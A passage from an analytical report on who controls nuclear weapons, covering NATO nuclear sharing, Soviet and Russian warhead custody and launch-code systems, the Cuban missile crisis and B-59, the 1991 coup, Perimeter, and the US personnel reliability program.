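NATO's present arrangement relies on dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. About 100 American B61-12 bombs are at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, according to China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese military and strongly opposes nuclear sharing, but its figure is close to earlier Western estimates. The bombs remain under American control. In war, allied pilots could deliver some of them if the United States released them and the pilots' governments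 agreed.

The bombs are now usually stored in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, rather than loaded on aircraft on alert as they were in the 1960s. A pilot who wanted to act alone would first have to get a bomb out of the vault and onto the aircraft, and then get past its lock.

Britain is preparing to rejoin the allies whose aircraft carry American bombs. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters for the NATO mission and base them at RAF Marham in eastern England. El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026) reported in August that Britain still planned to buy at least 12. The mission is some way off. Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* (2026) found that the government was still working out the fleet size, refuelling needs and other requirements.

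American aircraft have a separate nuclear mission at RAF Lakenheath, also in eastern England. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) used satellite images to track construction of a security fence around 22 aircraft shelters there, each with a vault for B61-12 bombs. According to its researchers, the work again raised the question of whether bombs had already arrived. Britain could keep its own F-35As at Marham on the ground, but its say over the American aircraft at Lakenheath would depend on the joint-decision understanding, if the two governments have kept it in force.

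All NATO allies except France belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss nuclear policy. They agreed in June 2026 to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning, as Arab News' *NATO says it agrees to modernize nuclear capabilities* (2026) reported. The United States permanently chairs the group's senior advisory body. Membership gives a country influence over plans in peacetime but no key to the weapons. During the Cold War, the group had no substantive role in wartime decisions.

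More countries may soon take a direct part. In June, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) described talks about new host countries but said that no agreement was imminent. A day later, Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were discussing their role (*Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, ABC News, 2026). By late August, Poland had made clear that it wanted to take part without having warheads on its territory (*Polónia apoia a defesa nuclear da NATO, sem ogivas no seu território*, Meireles, 2026).

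In November the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that Poland had applied to join the dual-capable aircraft programme (*Польських пілотів навчатимуть керувати F-35, оснащеними ядерними бомбами*, 2026). Polish pilots would train to fly F-35s with nuclear bombs, but the bombs would stay in other countries. Poland could refuse to fly the mission, and nobody at a Polish base could seize a bomb in peacetime. The arrangement would slow a response in a crisis, because somebody would have to bring the bombs to the aircraft or fly the aircraft to the bombs.

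## How did the Soviet Union and Russia divide control of nuclear weapons?

Soviet allies had no equivalent of NATO's dual key. The Soviet Union gave several of them missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons, but it kept every warhead and divided control among its own institutions. One organisation held the warheads, and others held the missiles and aircraft. The Communist Party had political officers in military units, and the KGB, the state security service, secured communications for the nuclear forces.

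Soviet forces also had a version of the two-person rule. SIPRI's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a study from the mid-1990s, describes a "more-than-one-man" rule under which no one person could complete any procedure for storing, moving or launching a nuclear weapon.

There is much less evidence about Soviet and Russian controls than about American ones. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces research project led by the analyst Pavel Podvig, says there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system. The chapter relies mostly on Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear communications.

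| Period | Main barrier to unauthorised use | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To the mid-1960s | Separate custodians kept warheads away from launchers | Soviet telegrams, East European archives, officers' memories |
| Late 1960s and 1970s | Electronic blocking devices on the weapons | Western research |
| From the early 1980s | Codes from three senior leaders | Blair, Yarynich and testimony about the 1991 coup |
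| Since 1991 | The same codes, with tactical warheads in storage | Russian statements and satellite images |

### Custody of the warheads

The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry handles every Russian nuclear weapon that is not attached to a missile or aircraft. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) counted twelve national storage sites and about 35 smaller ones near bases. It reconstructed the usual procedure for an air-launched weapon, partly from a semi-official history of the directorate:

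1. The forces receive an order to raise their readiness.
2. The directorate's troops take the weapons out of storage in their containers and load them on special trucks.
3. They drive to a designated part of the airfield, finish assembling the weapons if necessary and prepare them for loading.
4. They keep custody until they load the weapons on an aircraft that is ready to take off. The aircrew then takes over.

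For land-based tactical missiles, the missile unit and the warhead custodians usually meet at a point away from the missile base. A missile unit that wanted to act alone would therefore have to find the custodians and persuade or overpower them. This resembles the American system of the early 1950s, but in that system a civilian agency held the nuclear capsules, while both Russian groups belong to the same ministry. Storing warheads apart from missiles gives the least protection in a crisis, because the custodians may already have handed them over. Most deployed long-range missiles were never covered by this arrangement, since they carry their warheads all the time.

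Historians disagree about whether the KGB once had custody of warheads too. A CIA (1963) report, based on a human source, described KGB guards at the depots and KGB escorts who took warheads by rail to the units. During the Soviet break-up, the Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* still described military and KGB troops as controlling the weapons. But the Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate* calls that directorate the main military organisation responsible for nuclear munitions, and SIPRI describes the KGB's role only as securing communications. The KGB's control of communications is much better established than its custody of warheads. It may have guarded warheads in the early years and later lost that task, or its guards may have stood outside depots that the directorate ran.

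*The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) gives firmer evidence of what the allies could do, drawn from East German, Czechoslovak, Polish and Hungarian archives. Only Soviet troops controlled the roughly 16 warhead storage sites in East Germany, and a December 1965 treaty provided for three more in Czechoslovakia. A senior Eastern European official recalled that nobody on his side could enter the storage sites. If the Soviet Union had issued warheads to an allied army, that army's missiles and aircraft would have come under direct Soviet command.

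Romania repeatedly asked for a share in nuclear decisions in 1965 and 1966, with some support from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, but Moscow refused. Kramer thinks Soviet leaders might have accepted a dual key if they had not learned from the Cuban missile crisis how easily they could lose control. This is speculative, but Khrushchev had considered giving Fidel Castro command of the tactical nuclear forces in Cuba.

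### General Pliyev's authority in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba medium-range missiles that could reach American cities and tactical weapons to repel an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs. General Issa Pliyev commanded the force. Thirty years later General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, told a conference in Havana that Soviet commanders had permission to use the tactical weapons against an American landing.

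Gribkov produced a draft order, dated 8 September 1962, that would have let Pliyev decide for himself whether to use nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow. This is a form of predelegation. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed the order, but Gribkov said Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left for Cuba. Several of those commanders later said so too.

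Documents from the crisis week are evidence against this. On 22 October Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the missile division and the nuclear warheads. That night the Presidium, the top party leadership, considered using tactical weapons while holding back the strategic ones, according to meeting notes published by the National Security Archive. The notes then record an instruction that Pliyev's forces "initially should not use atomic weaponry".

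On 26 October Pliyev apparently told Moscow that he meant to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch. Historians do not have the text of this message, so Kramer inferred its contents from the reply and from what former officials remembered. Malinovsky (1962) replied on 27 October in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, which uses code names for both men. He wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow.

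The National Security Archive's historians read this ban as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would have had less reason to forbid something nobody in Cuba thought was allowed. Kramer argues that Pliyev never had this authority during the crisis. The word "confirm" supports Kramer's view because it implies an earlier ban, but it doesn't show what Malinovsky told his commanders in the summer. Most likely, some officers left for Cuba believing they could use tactical weapons if they lost contact, and Moscow had ruled this out by 22 October.

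Sources differ on whether Pliyev could have fired the weapons without authorization. The National Security Archive concluded that commanders in Cuba needed codes from Moscow for the medium-range missiles but could physically launch the tactical ones without them. Kramer found no technical locks on any of the nuclear weapons there. They could both be right if the codes were instructions to people rather than codes that unlocked the weapons. Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, said that his officers would release them, including the tactical ones, only after receiving their own special codes, separate from the order to the missile crews.

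Pliyev would therefore have needed Beloborodov's cooperation, or enough soldiers to take the warheads without it. Gribkov once claimed that Pliyev had ordered warheads out of storage on 26 October. Beloborodov denied that any had moved, and Gribkov later told Kramer that he could not be certain.

The arrangement held, but another event that week showed how much it depended on troops obeying orders. On 27 October Soviet air defence troops shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their orders allowed them to fire only on attacking aircraft. Kramer argues that the crisis persuaded Soviet leaders to supplement the procedural barriers with technical ones.

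### Did three officers have to agree on B-59?

On the same day, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba. It was one of four submarines that each carried one nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version of the story, Captain Valentin Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo, the political officer Ivan Maslennikov agreed, and Vasily Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by refusing.

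Accounts of this story differ on whose consent was required. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) reported that a captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board, but warned that the details were controversial. According to The National Interest's *How One Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, consent from the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov's was needed only because he happened to be aboard. Peace News presented the three-officer requirement as established fact.

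The submariners' accounts give this rule little support. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave the version that made the incident famous. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he said that a furious Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was still underwater, then calmed down and decided to surface "after consulting" Arkhipov and Maslennikov. Orlov did not mention a vote or say that either man could have blocked the order.

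Arkhipov spoke publicly about the episode only once, in 1997. He placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that an aircraft dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired its cannon close to the boat. He said that a captain might instinctively have dived and assumed that war had begun, but it soon became clear that the aircraft was firing past them. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in the decision.

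Other officers described what Arkhipov left out. The National Security Archive (2022) compared their accounts and noted that none of these officers had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky turned to the nuclear torpedo | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59 | Under water, after depth charges exploded nearby | He calmed down and consulted the other two officers |
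| Arkhipov | On B-59's conning tower | Not mentioned | He saw that the aircraft was not attacking |
| Ryurik Ketov | In command of another submarine | On the surface, after the aircraft fired | A signalman blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator | On B-59 | Under water, and again on the surface | The signals officer got stuck, and Arkhipov saw an American apology |

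The last row follows Peace News's summary of a history by Serhii Plokhy. The summary suggests that Savitsky may have given the order twice, which would reconcile Orlov's account with the others. The witnesses still disagree about how far the preparations went. According to Ketov, the order given on the surface never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but Peace News describes the crew closing the torpedo tube doors afterwards, so someone had probably begun to carry it out.

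Written rules are hard to find too. Arkhipov quoted the captain's instructions for conventional weapons, which allowed their use on orders from the head of the navy or "in case of an armed attack". For the nuclear torpedo, the National Security Archive (2012) reports oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and pierced the hull. Those instructions would have given a captain permission in advance, with no mention of two other officers. B-59's hull was intact. Alexander Mozgovoi, the journalist who published Orlov's account, thought Savitsky was the only one of the four captains who had considered "unauthorized use", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*.

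Savitsky would have needed another officer's help to use the torpedo, even if he had needed nobody's consent. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* describes a designated officer on each submarine who slept beside the weapon, would prepare it for use, and carried the only keys for loading it.

A formal three-officer rule is therefore possible but unproven, and the Russian files on the submarine mission were still classified in 2022. Arkhipov very probably helped to prevent a launch. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and held the same rank as Savitsky, captain second rank, so he could speak to him as an equal. In the later accounts, Arkhipov was also the one still on the tower, where he could see the American signals. The translation of his rank as "second captain" has probably led some writers to think he was second in command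 of B-59.

Even a three-officer rule would have been open to a common-cause failure, because conditions on board could have impaired the judgement of all three senior officers at once. Everyone had been breathing bad air in temperatures of about 50°C, and nobody could reach Moscow.

### Locks, codes and launch crews

The Soviet Union began fitting electronic blocking devices to its strategic missiles in the late 1960s and to tactical weapons by the early to mid-1970s, according to Kramer. They served the same purpose as American permissive action links. But a Russian source quoted by SIPRI said that some old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical devices or none.

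By the early 1990s, crews of land-based missiles needed a 12-digit code from higher command to launch. Blair, whom SIPRI quotes, wrote that a crew had three attempts to enter it before the equipment locked them out. The crew also needed a preliminary command first. An unauthorised attempt automatically alerted the central command post near Moscow, which could then disable the missiles.

A launch from a Soviet land-based missile centre involved at least three people, compared with two in an American one. SIPRI thought that any of them could in effect veto a launch, and that overcoming a refusal would take time and be hard to hide from superiors. But the top leadership could also bypass the crews and fire land-based missiles directly, so a crew's refusal could not reliably stop a launch ordered by Moscow.

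### Kazbek and its three terminals

Kazbek, a communications system that entered service in the early 1980s, was meant to let Soviet leaders respond to a surprise attack within minutes. It linked three portable terminals, called Cheget, one each for the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. Russia kept the arrangement. Journalists usually call the president's terminal the nuclear briefcase.

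Podvig's project describes roughly this sequence for a surprise attack:

1. Satellites and radars detect missiles, and the early-warning centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff.
2. The signal activates the three terminals, and their holders confer.
3. The president gives a preliminary command, which connects the links needed to send a launch order.
4. If the president then decides to retaliate, the General Staff sends the order and the codes to the forces.

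Accounts differ on whether the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must act before the president's order can go out. According to Blair, electronic equipment combined codes from the president and the defence minister, then added the chief's input, and only the complete code went to the commanders of the nuclear forces. Russian Life (2025) likewise reported that the other two terminals must confirm the president's order.

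Yarynich had written that the three men "together prepare the authorization", which might imply a check on the president. But Russian law and doctrine give the decision to the president alone. In *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, Korda (2020) therefore thought it more likely that the other terminals only passed on the order, though they might be necessary for doing so.

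These views are easier to reconcile if one separates authority from ability, as Lewis and Tertrais do. A defence minister may have no right to refuse but still be able to stop the process by doing nothing. That ability would depend on whether the president could quickly replace a minister who refused, or have someone else use the terminal, which is unclear from the available accounts.

Russia seems to have a clearer obstacle to a first strike. Normally, the equipment will not release the launch order without a "missile attack" signal. If no attack is under way, someone at the central command post must create the signal manually on orders from the president and the defence minister. Podvig's project concludes that this lets the military leadership prevent the president from deciding on a first strike alone. The project inferred this from the system's design, and nobody has tested it against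 a president who insisted. SIPRI adds that leaders planning a strike would probably already be in a command post that could issue the codes, so they would not need the briefcases.

The three terminals give little protection against a false warning, because they all carry the same information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, a Norwegian research rocket set off all three in January 1995, and their holders followed its flight together. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 also began with an error in the warning system.

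Requiring all three also makes a valid order easier to block. Suppose each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of being out of reach in a surprise attack. At least one would be missing about 14 percent of the time. If any two were enough, the order would fail less than 1 percent of the time, but two officials could then act without the president, and in August 1991 two of the three terminal holders were supporting a coup.

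### August 1991

The plotters confined Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, to his holiday residence at Foros in Crimea on 18 August. A small team of officers always travelled with him to operate his terminal. Tsypkin (2004) translated the officers' testimony in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, from a book by the prosecutors who investigated the coup. This testimony is some of the best evidence about how Kazbek worked.

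At 16:32 the officers' equipment signalled that almost all their communications had gone dead. Their commander, Vladimir Kirillov, asked General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, about the outage. Varennikov replied that this was how it should be and that the outage would last 24 hours. In Moscow, duty officers later told Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who was responsible for the system, that a rockslide had damaged a cable.

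The next morning, Boldyrev's superior at the General Staff ordered him to bring the terminal and its operators back to Moscow. Boldyrev could not telephone the operators until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call. They were supposed to take orders only from the president, but they left with the terminal that afternoon. They had erased its memory, which made it useless.

Gorbachev had lost the means to order a nuclear strike, but it is less clear whether the plotters could order one. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, each had a terminal and supported the coup. SIPRI thought Moiseyev might have had access to all three terminals for a day or two. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow switched off the other two terminals, and that the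 heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters. The account of that agreement is based on well-informed sources rather than published orders.

The vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, claimed to have taken over from Gorbachev. Under the succession rules Blair described, he should have received a reserve terminal, but there is no evidence that he did. Tsypkin thought senior officers were in no hurry to give one to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might soon lose power.

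Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the defence industry, said that the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. This seems to contradict Boldyrev, but Boldyrev was describing the normal route through the terminals, while Maslyukov was probably thinking of the emergency arrangements for when the leadership was dead or out of contact.

The 1991 coup is fairly good evidence that two terminals were not enough to launch through Kazbek. It is weaker evidence that the design alone prevented a launch, because the plotters apparently never tried to launch, and several commanders had decided not to help them. The telephone line was the easiest part of the system to attack. Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and by 2004 a protection service that answered only to the president had taken over his communications.

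### A political officer or a colleague of the same rank

In the Red Army's early decades, political commissars often had to countersign a commander's orders. The Soviet Union ended this in 1942 and made the political officer the commander's deputy for party matters. This change is another reason to doubt that Savitsky needed Maslennikov's formal consent, unless the navy had made a special rule for nuclear torpedoes.

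A political officer is well placed to notice disloyalty, and because he reports to his own superiors in the party, an officer planning a mutiny cannot assume that he will go along with it. But Savitsky was loyal. Orlov remembered him shouting that they would die and sink the Americans without disgracing the navy. A party official had no special reason to object to that, and according to The National Interest, Maslennikov agreed. Arkhipov, an experienced submariner of the same rank as Savitsky, was better able to see that Savitsky had misunderstood the situation.

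A colleague is an imperfect check because he belongs to the same service and may share its assumptions. To address this, the United States put civilians in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, cites the political scientist Paul Bracken's image of civilian authority as a "safety catch" on the military's trigger. This works as long as the civilians are more cautious than the soldiers. Wellerstein thinks that was probably true in the United States at least through the 1960s, but he doesn't assume it always will be.

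In August 1991 the KGB, which was supposed to protect the state against a disloyal military, instead cut off the lawful president, while several military commanders quietly refused to cooperate. An organization strong enough to stop the armed forces from misusing nuclear weapons may also be strong enough to stop the lawful commander from controlling those weapons. A second technician or launch officer has much less power to do that.

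Political checks and colleagues therefore work best against different dangers. An outside organisation makes it harder for a military unit to conspire, provided the organisation physically controls something the unit needs. A trained colleague is more likely to notice a misread signal or a wrong step. The 12th Main Directorate has some of both strengths because its troops understand the weapons and have their own chain of command, but it offers no protection if the Defence Ministry itself is disloyal.

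### What people do in Perimeter

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is a backup system for sending a launch order if an attack has destroyed the normal communication links. Its command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

Blair and Yarynich disagreed about whether Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, needed a person to order the launch. Blair wrote in 1993 that retaliation could in practice be automatic once leaders had switched the system to the right mode and a massive attack had taken place. Yarynich held that the system was only partly automatic and that officers in a protected bunker would still have to give the final command.

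The confusion likely comes from Perimeter's original plan, according to Podvig's project. Under that plan, a leader who received a first warning could activate the system, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless somebody stopped them within a set time. Officials rejected that version because they might be unable to stop the process. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed it.

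In the version that the project describes, officers at a central or reserve command post can order retaliation without the president only under three conditions:

- they have lost contact with the president;
- sensors have detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory;
- the president has already given permission for this kind of strike.

The officers could then use their own codes. This is conditional predelegation, and having people in the bunker matters because sensors and communications can both fail. The officers might notice, for example, that another headquarters could still be reached and had detected no attack. But they would have little time and no superior to ask, and refusing would mean overruling permission the president had already given.

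Perimeter could also make a mistaken launch less likely. A president who trusts it to retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. He can activate the system, wait to see whether any warheads arrive, and cancel the order if none do, provided he can reach the people in the bunker.

### Russian doctrine and Belarus in 2026

Under the revised principles on nuclear deterrence that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have no vote. The principles also widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons to include a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that critically threatened its sovereignty or territory.

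The formal rule may not always show who would decide in practice. From 2008 to 2012, Dmitry Medvedev was president and Putin was prime minister. Medvedev had the legal authority and the briefcase, but outsiders do not know whether he could have ordered a strike without Putin's approval, a question Korda repeated from Lewis and Tertrais. If Medvedev could not, Russia had an informal political check on its president for four years that appeared in no doctrine and depended entirely on Putin.

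Some of the custody problems of the Cold War have returned in Belarus. The last Soviet tactical weapons left the country by the spring of 1992, according to a chronology from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there again. He said that Russia would keep control of them and compared the plan to the American practice of keeping nuclear bombs in Europe. Russia had already adapted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry the weapons. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, has nevertheless spoken as if the decision to use them would be partly his.

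Russia and Belarus announced joint exercises with tactical nuclear weapons in May 2024, as Obozrevatel's *Top secret how the USSR tested the readiness of tactical nuclear weapons* (2024) noted. The exercises show that the two forces train together, but not who would hold the warheads or the codes in a war. If Russia follows its usual procedure in 2026, the 12th Main Directorate will guard any warheads in Belarus until it loads them. If it loaded one onto a Belarusian aircraft, it would be handing a nuclear weapon to a crew that answers to another government. The same problem led the United States to put coded locks on the bombs under allied aircraft.

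## Can unreliable people be screened out?

Partners can check each other only if at least one of them is sober, attentive and honest. The United States therefore tries to keep unreliable people out of nuclear work through a personnel reliability program, which screens candidates and continues to evaluate those it accepts.

Screening reduces the share of unfit pairs by a larger factor than the share of unfit individuals. Suppose that 5 percent of a force is unfit for duty on a given day, say because of drink, and that commanders assign partners at random. Both members are unfit in about 1 pair in 400. If screening lowers the unfit share to 1 percent, both are unfit in only 1 pair in 10,000. The calculation doesn't apply to conspirators, because they choose each other.

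### Who needs certification

Fred Iklé wrote his 1958 memorandum partly in response to the danger of mental disorder. Four years later, in November 1962, the Defense Department announced strict screening of nuclear personnel. The program's directive has carried the number 5210.42 since at least 1981, and the department reissued it in 1985 and 1993.

The detailed rules are now in a manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which it last amended in May 2022. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) still relied on this manual in September 2025, so it is probably still in force in 2026. It sorts jobs by what the holder could do to a weapon:

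- Critical positions combine access to a weapon with technical knowledge of it, or involve the codes and messages that control its use. Missile crews, submarine commanders and the technicians who modify warheads hold critical positions.
- Controlled positions give access without technical knowledge. Crane operators, drivers and many guards hold these.
- Clerks, cooks and others without access need no certification.

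People in critical positions must be eligible for access to Top Secret information, while those in controlled positions need only be eligible for Secret. NATO allies whose personnel have access to American weapons must run an equivalent program. The president, who can order the weapons' use, does not need to be certified.

### From the first interview to removal

A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether each person is reliable. Before certifying a candidate, the official must:

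1. check that the person has a suitable security clearance and a recent background investigation;
2. obtain a medical reviewer's advice, based on the candidate's health records;
3. read the personnel file in detail;
4. interview the candidate in person;
5. confirm that the candidate has the potential to do the job well.

Candidates also need emotional stability, sound judgement and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". If the investigation is unfinished, the official can grant interim certification, and access lists then mark the person's status.

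The medical review relies mostly on paperwork. A medical officer must evaluate the candidate only if the records are inadequate, and adds a mental health consultation if something suggests one is needed. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams called for standardised psychological tests and a physician's examination of every candidate. The current manual requires neither. By his account, France gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain did no special screening for nuclear work.

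Screening at entry can't catch problems that the work itself causes. In *Human Fallibility*, Dumas (2023) argues that people in very boring jobs may drink or take drugs to get through the day. He mentions an American sailor who said he took LSD almost every day while steering an aircraft carrier.

The program therefore continues after certification. Officials must observe people on a "frequent and consistent" basis, and the services test them for drugs. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Some people who handle command codes also face random polygraph examinations. Everyone certified must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program* gives a pending divorce as an example.

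An official who has doubts about someone can suspend that person from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. To decertify someone, which removes them from those duties, the official must give written reasons and get approval from a more senior reviewing official. The removal goes on the person's permanent record. Some findings require decertification, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks.

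People who have been removed can sometimes return. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder must complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation, and then get approval from the head of the service or agency.

These safeguards may weaken when they matter most. Abrams noted that the rules of his time described the program as a peacetime one that might be impractical in war. In a crisis, unscreened people could end up in control of nuclear weapons.

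### How many people lose their certification

Abrams collected the Defense Department's annual figures for 1975 to 1990. They include these years:

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

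The program shrank because the United States had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and used more automated surveillance. Over the 16 years, officials decertified about 66,000 people for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of removals |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 20% |
| Court martial, civil conviction or contempt for the law | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 15% |
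| Alcohol abuse | 11% |
| Negligence | 8% |

The program covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This total isn't comparable with the Cold War figures because the Air Force had just moved its guards to a separate set of standards. Those standards covered another 36,464 people, including guards at bases without nuclear weapons.

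### What a removal rate can show

A removal rate can fall because the force contains fewer unfit people, because the first screening has improved, or because commanders have become more lenient. Abrams found no evidence of leniency. He thought the main cause was the "zero tolerance" drug policy of 1981, together with urine testing. Removals for drugs fell sharply while removals for alcohol rose, which supports his explanation.

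Abrams was less convincing about how many unreliable people were still on duty. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported his earlier argument that, because about 5,000 people were removed each year, thousands with similar problems must be at work at any time. A Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the program. In 1991 Abrams wrote that the latest figures implied at least 1,900 "unstable individuals" in the force at any one time.

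But 1,900 was the number of people removed in a year. The number of unreliable people on duty at any moment depends on how long their problems go unnoticed. If officials take six months on average to find a problem, 1,900 removals a year imply about 950 people on duty with an undiscovered problem. If they take two years, the number is 3,800. People whose problems are never found would add to either figure. Some of those removed were only negligent or poorly motivated, so "unstable" is too strong a word for the whole group.

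A removal doesn't prove that the person was dangerous, either. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom the program had earlier removed or rejected, and found that 2,628 (83 percent) could now qualify. Some had since recovered from a medical problem, so the first decision may have been right. The Air Force also had a reason to be lenient, because it was short of qualified guards and those who failed had to retrain or leave.

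### Why a rare danger is hard to find

Suppose that two people in a force of 20,000 would misuse a weapon if they had the chance, and that a screening method detects 80 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.6 dangerous people and about 600 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 376 is correct. There is also a 36 percent chance that it misses at least one of the two dangerous people.

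The same method does much better against a common problem. The second column assumes that 600 of the 20,000 people have a drinking problem.

| | Two dangerous people | 600 people with a drinking problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 1.6 | 480 |
| Missed | 0.4 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 600 | 582 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.3% | 45% |

If officials acted only when a second, independent test of equal quality agreed with the first, the 600 false alarms would fall to about 18. But each dangerous person would have only a 64 percent chance of being caught, and the chance of catching both people would fall to 41 percent.

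Pairing and screening therefore guard against different risks. If commanders assign partners at random, the two dangerous people have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being paired, so each will almost certainly work beside someone who could stop them. Screening adds little to that protection. It is more useful against drinking, drugs and exhaustion, which are common enough to affect both partners at once.

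### Reasons to stay silent

The program depends heavily on people reporting themselves, but someone who admits to a drinking problem or severe stress may lose their job and possibly their career. Treatment also leaves a record that officials can read. The more often officials punish honest reports, the more reason people have to avoid doctors and say nothing. Nobody has good figures on how much people hide, because problems that people hide successfully don't get recorded.

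The current manual reduces this pressure in a few ways. Officials can suspend someone without starting decertification, and can give credit to people who correct a false statement before anyone confronts them. Sexual assault victims can get confidential care, and the medical officer can recommend their suspension without telling the commander what happened.

Colleagues also fail to report warning signs. Abrams described four cases involving certified men linked to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, all between January 1989 and January 1990. A young Marine killed himself on guard duty after weeks of alarming behaviour that his co-workers had not reported. The other three men committed murders. One of them, Shyam Drizpaul, who worked on a submarine's missile controls, shot dead two crew members and a shop clerk and then killed himself. People around him had known that he drank too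 much, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

None of these men misused a nuclear weapon. But recent reviews of their files had found no problem, while in at least two cases the people around them had seen clear warning signs. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reported that the Defense Department was revising the directive to put more emphasis on reports by peers.

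Commanders have reasons not to enforce screening strictly. Abrams pointed out that strict enforcement can leave a unit without people it needs, and that frequent drug searches can damage morale. A short-handed commander might also use someone known to be unstable for a brief assignment.

By the early 2010s Air Force officials had the opposite problem of reacting to almost anything. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) found the program "mired in bureaucratic excesses". Many airmen saw it as a huge record-keeping exercise in which only perfection was acceptable. Inspectors checked hundreds of medical and personnel files, and one inspection finding concerned the wrong colour of ink. They could also fault a commander for certifying someone who had merely had a routine eye examination. According to GAO, some units responded by suspending people for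 every medical appointment off the base.

Suspending everyone who sees a doctor protects the commander from criticism, but people learn to avoid seeing one. The commander also learns very little from the suspensions, because one for an eye test looks much like one for a serious illness.

### The reforms after 2014

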